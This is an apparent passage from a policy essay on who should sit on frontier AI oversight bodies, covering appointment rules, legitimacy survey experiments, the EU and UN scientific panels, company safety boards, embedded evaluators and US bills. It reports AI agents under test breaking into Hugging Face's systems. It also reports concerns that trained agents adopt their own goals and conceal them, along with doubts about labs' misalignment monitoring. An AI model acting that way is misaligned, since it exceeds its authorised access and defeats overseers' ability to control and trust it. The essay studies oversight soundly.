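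Staggered terms would slow an appointer's takeover of a body without requiring a lawsuit. If a 15-seat body has five-year terms and three of them end each year, a new appointer needs two years to fill six seats, enough to block a two-thirds vote. Filling a simple majority takes three years, and filling two-thirds takes four. Staggering works only if the appointer cannot dismiss members early, and it would not have helped Blackburn, whose term had ended.

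### Do vague criteria help appointers?

Broad membership could make this kind of control easier. If a rule requires only "diverse perspectives", an appointer can replace a critic with an ally from another field and claim to have increased diversity. Such a rule did little to constrain appointments to the President's Council.

The vaccine committee provides a more direct test, because Kennedy changed its rules after losing in court. pharmaphorum's *Kennedy changes vaccine panel charter after legal setback* reports that a new charter took effect a couple of weeks after the ruling. The charter broadened the areas of expertise members could have and added criteria for balance by geography and speciality. The IPCC uses similar criteria for respectable reasons, but on the vaccine committee a wider list of acceptable expertise would make it easier to defend the kind of appointee the judge had considered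 unqualified.

But narrow criteria did not stop Kennedy. The old charter was fairly specific, and he still appointed people who did not appear to meet it. The charter mattered because it gave the judge something to compare the appointments with. The Climate Working Group was a small panel of specialists, so a rule admitting only scientists would not have excluded its members. On almost any disputed question, appointers with a free choice can find a few qualified people who hold the view they want.

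Some precise rules instead give control to the profession that a board is supposed to regulate. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022), published by a group that campaigns against licensing restrictions, found that dozens of states require the governor by law to choose board members from a list drawn up by the profession's own association.

The opposite worry is that a body of only specialists will share the industry's assumptions even if the industry pays none of them. People who trained together and do similar work may consider the same risks normal. Conflict-of-interest rules cannot correct this, because there is no payment to disclose. The leniency of medical boards in the 1960s is consistent with shared assumptions of this kind. Discipline increased eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, as boards began to add non-physicians, but Law and Hansen note that the boards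 also gained money, staff and independence over the same period.

Lay members may notice, as they did in Virginia, that specialists are excusing something the public would not. They are less likely to notice a flawed technical assumption. The biologists who wrote the first US rules on recombinant DNA needed experts on infection to catch such flaws. On a frontier AI body, a statistician or an aviation-safety engineer might question a test that machine-learning researchers take for granted.

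A rule can secure that kind of breadth by specifying the experience each seat requires. It could reserve one seat for someone who has investigated disease outbreaks and another for someone who has certified aircraft, and require that neither has worked for an AI company in the past five years. An appointer could still look for a sympathetic epidemiologist, but could not give that seat to a political scientist instead.

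## Whether broad membership makes decisions more acceptable

A competent and independent body can still fail if people refuse to accept its decisions. Perceived legitimacy is separate from whether the body has a right to decide. Most of a country might accept a popular dictator, or reject a fair court's ruling in favour of an unpopular minority. Surveys can't settle philosophers' arguments about that right, but researchers can measure acceptance, and several have tested whether it depends on who takes part in a decision.

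### Balanced panels and all-male panels

The best-known experiments concern gender. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (*All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, 2018) asked a representative sample of Americans to read an invented news story about an eight-member committee of state legislators. The committee was either all male or half female, and it either raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment.

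Respondents thought the procedure fairer, trusted the institution more and were more willing to accept the decision when half the committee's members were women, whichever way the committee decided. This was true of men and women, Republicans and Democrats. It was also true when the committee decided on penalties for mistreating farm animals. The first survey took place in November 2016, and Clayton and colleagues got the same results in June 2017.

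Women's presence on the committee also made people, especially men, view the decision itself more favorably, but only when the committee lowered the penalties for harassment. Adding members from an affected group can therefore increase acceptance of a decision that harms the group, so greater acceptance is not evidence of a better decision.

Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate* reports that a single woman among seven men brought no benefit in a preliminary test. One lay member on a panel of engineers might similarly look like a token, though the experiment did not test this.

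Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2025), in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, extended the work to 12 democracies and more than 17,000 people, of whom 13,274 passed the attention checks. This time respondents read about a city council that made some employees take training on sexual harassment. They rated the decision 0.30 standard deviations higher when the council was gender-balanced than when it was all male, and the procedure 0.85 higher. The effect on the procedure rating is large, because it means the typical reader of the balanced version rated the procedure higher than roughly 80% of those who read the all-male version. But one of the three questions used to measure views of the procedure asked how fair the process was "thinking for a moment about the gender composition of the council", which must have increased the effect.

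Some respondents read that the balance resulted from a rule requiring parties to run equal numbers of men and women. For them, the benefit was only slightly smaller, at 0.23 for the decision and 0.74 for the procedure. In the United States and Britain, however, the rule eliminated the benefit for the decision, although people still preferred the procedure to an all-male one. Reserved seats for lay members are a different kind of quota, and people may feel differently about them.

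### Decisions that people dislike

A harder test is whether membership matters to people who dislike the decision. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then described to each participant a fictional process that ended in the opposite of what that person wanted.

A third of the respondents read that no citizens' assembly had taken part. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the decision they disliked, and that the final decision followed its advice. The rest read that an assembly had agreed with them, but that the final decision went against its advice. In each group, half read that parliament made the final decision and half read that voters made it in a referendum. The table shows the effects on a scale from 0 to 10.

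| Change in the process | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice was followed, compared with no assembly | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice was overruled, compared with no assembly | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept, but the effect is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and depends on the government following the assembly's advice. The recommendation may also have persuaded some respondents that they had been wrong about basic income, in which case the decision no longer went against their views. The benefits were mainly among people with little trust in politicians, who would probably be the hardest for a new regulator to win over.

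In Ireland, it did no harm when parliament or the voters overruled the assembly. But an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium found that political support was lower when a government rejected an assembly's recommendations than when it had never asked for any. The Belgian researchers asked about the decision-maker as well as the process and the outcome, which may partly explain why the results differ. Someone can think a process was fairer because citizens took part and still resent the politicians who ignored them. A government therefore takes a risk if it asks an assembly for advice on AI that it doubts it will follow.

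People also care about who is in the assembly. In another experiment, with 1,308 people, Germann found that assemblies made a process seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in their composition mattered. Assemblies on AI could have this problem if people worried about AI volunteer more often than others and the press reports it.

### Experts or citizens as advisers

None of these experiments included experts as an alternative, but *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) did. It compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice: experts, written consultations, public meetings, interest groups and opinion polls. The study used 2,376 respondents and 42 policy issues. Respondents saw decisions as more legitimate when an assembly had given advice than when no one had, but advice from experts and written consultations raised legitimacy more. Opinion polls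 were the only source that lowered it. Telling respondents that an assembly was representative, or that its members had deliberated, made no noticeable difference.

Advice of any kind raised perceived legitimacy when parliament took the decision, but not when the decision was made by referendum. The effect was largest among people who disliked the outcome, but it did not make them more willing to accept that outcome. The Irish experiment, however, found greater acceptance when the government followed the assembly's recommendations. The evidence on acceptance is therefore mixed, though broad participation fairly reliably improves the losing side's opinion of the process.

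In Graham's experiment, experts and citizens gave separate advice, and in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, the councils consisted of politicians. None of these experiments described a technical regulator with both specialists and lay members on its board, so their results apply to such a body only by analogy.

### Whom the public wants to oversee AI

Answers to surveys about AI vary widely with the question. Companies came first when Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked who should be responsible for AI safety, but last when Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems before release. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports a University of Toronto survey in which people chose companies as regulators but did not trust them to regulate themselves. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* covers a British survey that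 offered regulators as an alternative to companies acting alone.

| Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,840 US voters, 2026 | Who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI? | Companies developing it 43%; government 28%; independent third-party body 26% |
| US public, 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release? (More than one answer possible) | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
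| 24,000 people in 21 countries, 2023 | Who should regulate AI? Do you trust technology companies to regulate themselves? | Companies were the preferred regulator; 21% trusted them to regulate themselves |
| More than 3,500 UK residents | Who should oversee AI safety? | Over 75% chose government or independent regulators over private companies alone |

These answers can be reconciled, since many respondents may think that AI companies have a duty to make their products safe and that somebody else should check. Car makers are responsible for fitting brakes that work, but few people would let them certify their own cars. Politically active Americans were more likely to want an outside check. In Verasight's survey, 31% of primary voters chose the third-party body, compared with 23% of people who did not vote in primaries.

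Americans seem to favour scientists as decision-makers on the most advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults who should determine whether and how to develop AI that matches or exceeds human experts. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that around half of the respondents favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. The institute campaigns for strict limits on such AI, and respondents read descriptions of these systems before answering. Those who knew least about what AI can already do put technology companies first.

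In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a stricter method. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in their purpose (safety or innovation), their reach (national or international) and whether "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop the rules. Support was 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation, but only about three points higher for government than for firms, so the public seems to care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms.

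In the same experiment, respondents in five of the countries preferred international to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Adding foreign members to a body might therefore increase its acceptance least in the two countries that lead in AI.

These surveys show that people want oversight to be independent of companies, and in some cases expert, but they provide little evidence that people want lay members. In Britain, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% support an independent regulator with enforcement powers, but people could want one staffed entirely by engineers. Verasight's "independent third-party body" could likewise be a testing laboratory or a citizens' assembly. Lay people who have taken part in AI policy do want a larger role. Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*,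 an article by a British public advisory panel, argues that people's lived experience should guide how companies build AI. It says that less than a quarter of the population feel that current decisions about AI represent their views and values. Researchers could test whether lay seats would change that by describing the same AI regulator with and without them.

### Why defer to people chosen by lottery?

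Even if such a test showed that people would happily accept an assembly's decisions, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would say that they had no good reason to. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she challenges two claims that supporters of assemblies often make together: that an assembly mirrors the public, because a lottery chose it, and that its members reach better judgements than the public, because they have studied the question. After studying it, the members may no longer think as the public does.

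In the 1994 British poll on crime, the belief that sending more offenders to prison was effective went from a majority view to a minority one. Someone who held that belief but did not take part could not tell whether a weekend of discussion would have changed their mind. If such an assembly made the law, that person would have to obey it without having heard the arguments, and could not vote the members out. Lafont calls this blind deference, and objects to rule by experts for the same reason. Lafont would still hold assemblies, but would use their conclusions to start a public debate instead of ending one.

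One reply is that people can have good reasons to defer. They accept the verdicts of criminal juries without hearing the evidence because they know that the jurors had nothing to gain and both sides presented a case. The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue that citizens can use an assembly as a trusted guide in much the same way. This reply is especially strong for frontier AI because some of the evidence, such as how a model helps with making a biological weapon, is too dangerous to publish. The public therefore has to trust someone who has examined it.

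The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* offers another reply, that people who feel a psychological attachment to randomly chosen citizens can feel represented by them without having elected them. That may explain why people accept assemblies, but it doesn't answer Lafont's question of whether they should.

The simplest reply to Lafont's objection is to keep assemblies advisory, so that voters can still remove whoever makes the decision. Ireland went further on abortion by letting voters decide in a 2018 referendum after an assembly had made recommendations. The objection therefore seems strong when an assembly sets the acceptable level of risk by itself, but much weaker when it advises a legislature that sets that level. The Irish experiment fits this view, since a vote open to everyone increased acceptance more than an assembly did.

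### Do results matter more than membership?

Some would argue that this discussion overrates procedure. People want a safety regulator to keep them safe, and may not care much who sits on it as long as it does. If lay members made technical mistakes more likely, adding them would be a mistake even if the only aim were legitimacy, because one visible failure could damage public trust more than years of narrow membership.

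Aviation provides some support. For decades, other countries largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of American aircraft, even though the agency is a body of specialists. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators later insisted on their own review. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research showing that public preferences about regulating nuclear power are also highly sensitive to dramatic events.

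The 737 MAX is ambiguous evidence for relying on specialists alone, because the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and critics blamed that closeness as well as the technical errors. A safety regulator's successes are also mostly invisible, because nobody sees the epidemic that a blocked model would have helped to start. Until a failure or near miss gives people results to judge, acceptance of an AI body may have to depend on how it makes decisions. Respondents in the experiments above were not told whether the decision had turned out well, so the experiments cannot show how much a technical failure would reduce acceptance compared with narrow membership.

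### Acceptance by companies and governments

All these experiments measure what people say about fictional decisions. Such answers can resemble real choices. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey choices with Swiss referendums on whether to naturalise individual immigrants, and the results from the best survey design came close to the actual votes. But those voters only had to mark a ballot, whereas an AI company that accepts a regulator's decision might have to give up a profitable launch.

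Companies and governments also comply for different reasons. Governments find IPCC reports hard to reject partly because they helped to produce them, which is a separate reason from the breadth of the authorship. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI despite wide consultation on it. A body's power to impose fines may matter more to whether a company complies than the breadth of its membership.

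Researchers could study this at existing regulators. For example, they could extend Law and Hansen's comparison of American medical boards to test whether doctors challenged fewer decisions in court after public members joined.

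## Who sits on today's AI oversight bodies

The bodies that assess frontier AI include expert panels at the EU and the UN, boards that AI companies created to supervise themselves, and outside specialists who work inside the companies. Most can advise or publish, but very few can stop a release. Several began work only in 2026, so it is easier to find out who their members are than what effect they have.

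### The EU's sixty experts

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 1 June 2026, it has had a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel helps to develop tests, advises on which models pose a "systemic risk", and can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. In all of these tasks the panel assesses evidence, and the AI Office decides how to respond.

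The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing the panel's members. Together, members must cover several disciplines, including fundamental rights where appropriate. Nobody may serve while employed by an AI provider or under a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. Each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets at most three members, and at least one if a suitable candidate applies. People from these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

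Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticized the national quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission had appointed anyone. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted specialists who had tested such models from outside the companies that build them, and said that earlier European expert groups full of AI generalists had produced mixed results.

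The European Commission's list of members does not show who missed out, but it suggests that the quotas did less damage than Zenner feared. Every eligible country except Liechtenstein has a member, so the guarantee accounts for 29 of the 60 seats, and some of those 29 members would surely have been chosen anyway. Eleven members come from outside the quota countries, one fewer than the rules allow. The panel includes several people of the kind Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research.

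The independence rule has gaps. It applies only during a member's term, so it did not exclude Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. They probably understand the company better than most of their colleagues, which is a good reason to have them. The rule is less clear about contracts between a company and a member's organisation. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research as one of its outside assessors. Members' declarations of interest are public, so outsiders can at least look for links like this one.

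### Sixty votes and three readers

A panel of 60 could easily be unwieldy, so the Commission gives each task to a lead member, called a rapporteur, and up to two contributors. A member with little relevant knowledge therefore does no harm to most of the panel's work. Such members can affect votes, however, because an alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes, no matter how many take part. If 15 members seldom voted, 31 of the other 45 (69%) would have to agree. The panel can avoid this problem with a "silence procedure", which counts members who raise no objection as agreeing, but an alert could then pass when hardly anyone had studied it.

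With the support of a third of the members, a rapporteur can request documents from a company. The AI Office decides whether the request is justified, and if the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may read them. The other 57 members could then be voting on an alert based largely on what their three colleagues tell them, so their agreement would add much less than 57 independent judgements.

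The panel also depends on the Commission, which chooses the members, decides whether to renew their two-year terms and helps to run the secretariat. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. All 60 terms end together, so the Commission could replace everyone at once if it disliked the panel.

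The panel was appointed late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained full powers to investigate companies a year later. Applications closed in September 2025, but members were appointed more than eight months after that, so there was no panel for ten months of that year. The Commission's own technical capacity is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

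In October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The incidents became the first test of the EU's powers that month, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether the panel's advice prompted any of this, and no qualified alert had become public by early December. The members met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

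Companies and campaigners sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on a wider range of questions about the Act. At its meeting on 16 November, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests, from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial interests, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group. The Forum adopted its rules of procedure the same day, so it has no record to judge yet. Members can argue openly for their interests there without voting on the technical findings, whereas interested parties can vote on such findings on JTC 21, the EU's standards committee for AI.

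### The UN's forty

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also assesses evidence, but for every government and without any regulator to act on its warnings. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General put forward 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any country. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint them for three years. The panel's wide membership did not win the support of the United States, where most frontier companies are based. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the US and Paraguay voted against, and that the US called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

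The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists four employees of large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The EU's rule would probably have excluded all four. The UN instead requires members to disclose their interests. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke questions whether the panel can be free of the industry's influence under these rules. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says independence from big technology companies was one of the few things governments widely agreed on.

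As with the IPCC, the panel's members are more geographically spread by citizenship than by workplace. Two members are American, but citizens of Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Italy and Saint Kitts and Nevis also work at American universities or companies. Most members are computer scientists. The exceptions include a philosopher, an expert on children's rights online, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. Ressa counts as a lay member, but as a Nobel laureate she is not typical of the general public.

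Oweke explains that the resolution creating the AI panel left out rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval because governments could not agree on them, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to devise procedures while it was already writing its first report. At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides these rules. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

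### Three months to write a report

The panel published its first assessment in July 2026, after meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members had full discretion over the content. No government approved the assessment line by line, which is a large part of why it took three months when an IPCC assessment takes years.

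The panel's broad membership probably contributed to some of the report's best material. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. Two of the panel's members, Tuka Alhanai and Anna Korhonen, have published research on how badly AI serves less common languages. A panel made up only of people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities could easily have overlooked the subject.

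Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum belonged to the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so they are not hostile to the idea of one. They first object that the panel played down its disagreements. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member is expected to endorse every point.

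This is fair, although the report does acknowledge disputes among researchers. It says, for example, that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy diverge because they rest on different assumptions, and that nobody yet understands well how far AI could help someone cause a pandemic. But it does not reveal where the panel's members disagreed, which a government would want to know when the specialists come from 40 backgrounds. If 35 members thought a risk was serious and five thought it was negligible, a reader could not tell this from a panel in which everyone was mildly worried.

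Tucker and colleagues' second complaint is that the report relies on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The blogger flyingpenguin gives an example in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The report's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two pages by Anthropic and one by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme for using the model. The Mozilla page deserves more weight than the blogger allows, because Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and could check whether the faults the model found in it were real. Even so, Anthropic decided who could try the model. The panel's job is to review existing research, so it could not have run its own tests whatever its members' nationalities and disciplines.

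The critics also think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and they suspect this reflects the interests of its most prominent members. This is harder to establish, because the summary's discussion of risks opens with AI-generated child abuse images and deaths linked to chatbots before it reaches loss of control. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask the panel to explain how it chose its priorities, since neither side can currently show that the balance is right.

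### What the panel has done since

The UN's published answers deal with part of this. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. But when Tucker and colleagues wrote, the UN had not published members' declarations, as the EU does, or said how much each donor gave. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Ties to a company's funders are weaker than ties to the company, but published declarations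 would let people judge such ties for themselves.

The panel has shown that a broad group can work quickly. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released a brief about the incident on 21 September, summarised in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and raised the graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The accompanying announcement was less careful and declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

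Oweke points out that these faster briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel issued this one as an unedited advance version. A second brief, on how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI, followed in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The subject fits the panel's membership, and China had asked the panel to prioritize it.

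### One scientist in three places

The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its 2023 AI summit, does much the same job as the UN panel but has a different structure. Bengio chairs it and leads a team of specialist writers. Around 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers have the final say. Countries are therefore consulted, while the writers can be chosen for their expertise regardless of nationality. On the UN panel, the same 40 people have to provide both geographical balance and expertise.

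The two reports are not independent. The UN panel cites the safety report for one of its central points, that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Bengio chairs one body, co-chairs the other and sits on the EU's panel. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes similar overlaps in Britain, where the government awarded Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because of his role as chair. Kahl argues that each role may be properly governed while nobody checks how the roles fit together.

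Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive, and any of these bodies would have good reason to want him. But the three bodies together are less diverse than their separate member lists suggest, so a government should not count agreement among them as three independent confirmations.

### Boards inside the companies

Some company boards have powers that the international panels lack. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The first five, announced in 2023, were the head of the RAND Corporation, three people who ran charities, and an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano. Christiano left the following year to work for the US government. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a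 national-security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court.

Most of these trustees are laypeople on AI, so the trust comes close to the lay majority that governs Britain's fertility regulator. The trust's power is indirect, because it picks directors and does not rule on individual models. Anthropic says a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

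OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act more directly, because it can require the company to delay or halt a release. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the committee had four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a corporate lawyer. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware protect the committee's authority. That November, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release.

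The committee covers several disciplines, but only one of its four members was a machine learning specialist. It learns about a model mainly from OpenAI's staff. It has more power over releases than any other body discussed here, but the public knows almost nothing about how it uses that power.

### Specialists with a desk in the lab

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from the evaluator METR now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

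OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on subjects it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's October review of a section of Anthropic's risk report shows the value of such access. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. METR thought this was probably right, but because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of good safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its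 monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

Whoever its members were, a panel that read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably. Access prevented that mistake in this case, and adding members could not have. But the company agreed to that access and could end it, whereas a bank cannot end its examiners' access. METR's staff also come from a fairly small community of AI safety researchers, who may share blind spots.

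| Body | Who chooses the members | Main task | Strongest power | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Assessing evidence | Formal alert to the AI Office | Company documents, if the Commission obtains them |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Assessing evidence | Publication | Existing research |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and organisers; governments nominate advisers | Assessing evidence | Publication | Existing research |
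| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Choosing directors | Control of a board majority | What the company shares |
| OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's board | Release decisions | Halting a release | Briefings from company staff |
| Evaluators inside labs | Company and evaluator, by agreement | Assessing evidence | Publication, with redactions | Internal records and systems, within agreed limits |

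Four of the six bodies assess evidence, and none is tasked with deciding for the public how much risk is acceptable. Frontier companies still largely set those limits.

### The bills in Congress

The three American bills would move some of this work into the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues describe how the bills differ on who would do the checking and when.

- The FRONTIER Act relied heavily on licensed private verifiers in its July version. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
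- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would need enough specialists to judge every one of them on time.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the bank-examiner model that Anthropic has in mind, because the evaluators would work for the government and the company being evaluated could not withdraw their access. The Act would require many more evaluators than the government now employs, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

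These provisions would give a share in the decisions to officials in a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. None would in itself give a share to lay people or people from other disciplines. The vaccine committee's history suggests that before Congress gives a regulator the power to block a model, it should decide who may be appointed, for how long, and who can remove them.

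## Dividing the work in a frontier AI oversight body

A government that wants to decide how much risk frontier AI companies may take, and to have the power to block a release, could choose between four designs:

- an *inspectorate* of specialists, which tests models and rules on their release;
- a *mixed board*, on which specialists and lay members do every task together;
- a *lay-majority authority*, which decides on specialists' advice, as Britain did with mitochondrial donation;
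- *separate bodies*, each with its own task and its own kind of member.

| Design | Competence | Capture | Legitimacy | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Strong on testing | Staff may share the industry's assumptions or want its jobs | Good for findings, weak for deciding acceptable risk | Fastest | Few people see dangerous results |
| Mixed board | A majority can outvote the members who know most | One set of appointments controls everything | Better, unless lay members look like tokens | Slow if part-time | All voters need access, or some vote blind |
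| Lay-majority authority | Depends on its advisers | Industry cannot outvote the public, but advisers can steer it | Probably good | Moderate | Lay members rely on summaries |
| Separate bodies | Suits members to tasks | An appointer or company must win over several bodies | Probably good, if people can tell who is responsible | Fast on releases, if limits already exist | Only assessors and release officials need full access |

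No government has tried all four on frontier AI, so these ratings are inferences from other fields.

The inspectorate resembles the "release gate" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Regulators would authorise potentially high-risk models based on independent tests, including some during training, and could demand further tests or stronger safeguards. Such testing is a good way to find out what a model can do. But the inspectors would also have to decide what "acceptably safe" meant, a judgment they would not have been selected to make.

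Most published advice on mixed boards is about company ethics boards. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, recommend technical, ethical and legal expertise, along with diversity of gender, race and region. They found that most boards had 10 to 20 members. They say a company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of how the member decided a case. They also warn that a high quorum or voting threshold biases a board towards inaction.

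Good membership rules don't help much if the company can ignore the board. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Two controversial appointments to Google's council provoked staff petitions, and the company closed the council a week after announcing it.

Votes by a mixed board with real power would also be hard to interpret. If the board voted 9–6 to block a model, nobody could tell whether the majority thought the risk was higher than the minority did or was less willing to accept it. More testing might resolve a disagreement about the size of the risk, but not one about how much risk to accept. Separate bodies would make it clear which kind of disagreement it was.

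For frontier AI, separate bodies look like the best of the four designs. A council can set the level of acceptable risk before any model comes up for a decision, and dangerous details can stay with a few people. But the design has serious weaknesses, and some of the remedies make it more like a mixed board.

### A council of states above a committee of experts

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative made a detailed proposal for dividing this kind of work while the UN was negotiating its scientific panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) covers only the assessment of evidence, but splits control of that assessment between governments and experts.

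| Part | Members | Job | Decides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | 40 states, elected for three years | Approve the experts and the annual report | Two-thirds |
| Expert committee | 15–20 people with no current ties to industry or government, on renewable two-year terms | Draft the annual report and choose the working groups | Consensus on the annual report |
| Four working groups | 15–20 specialists each | Report every six months, and sooner on urgent topics | Consensus |

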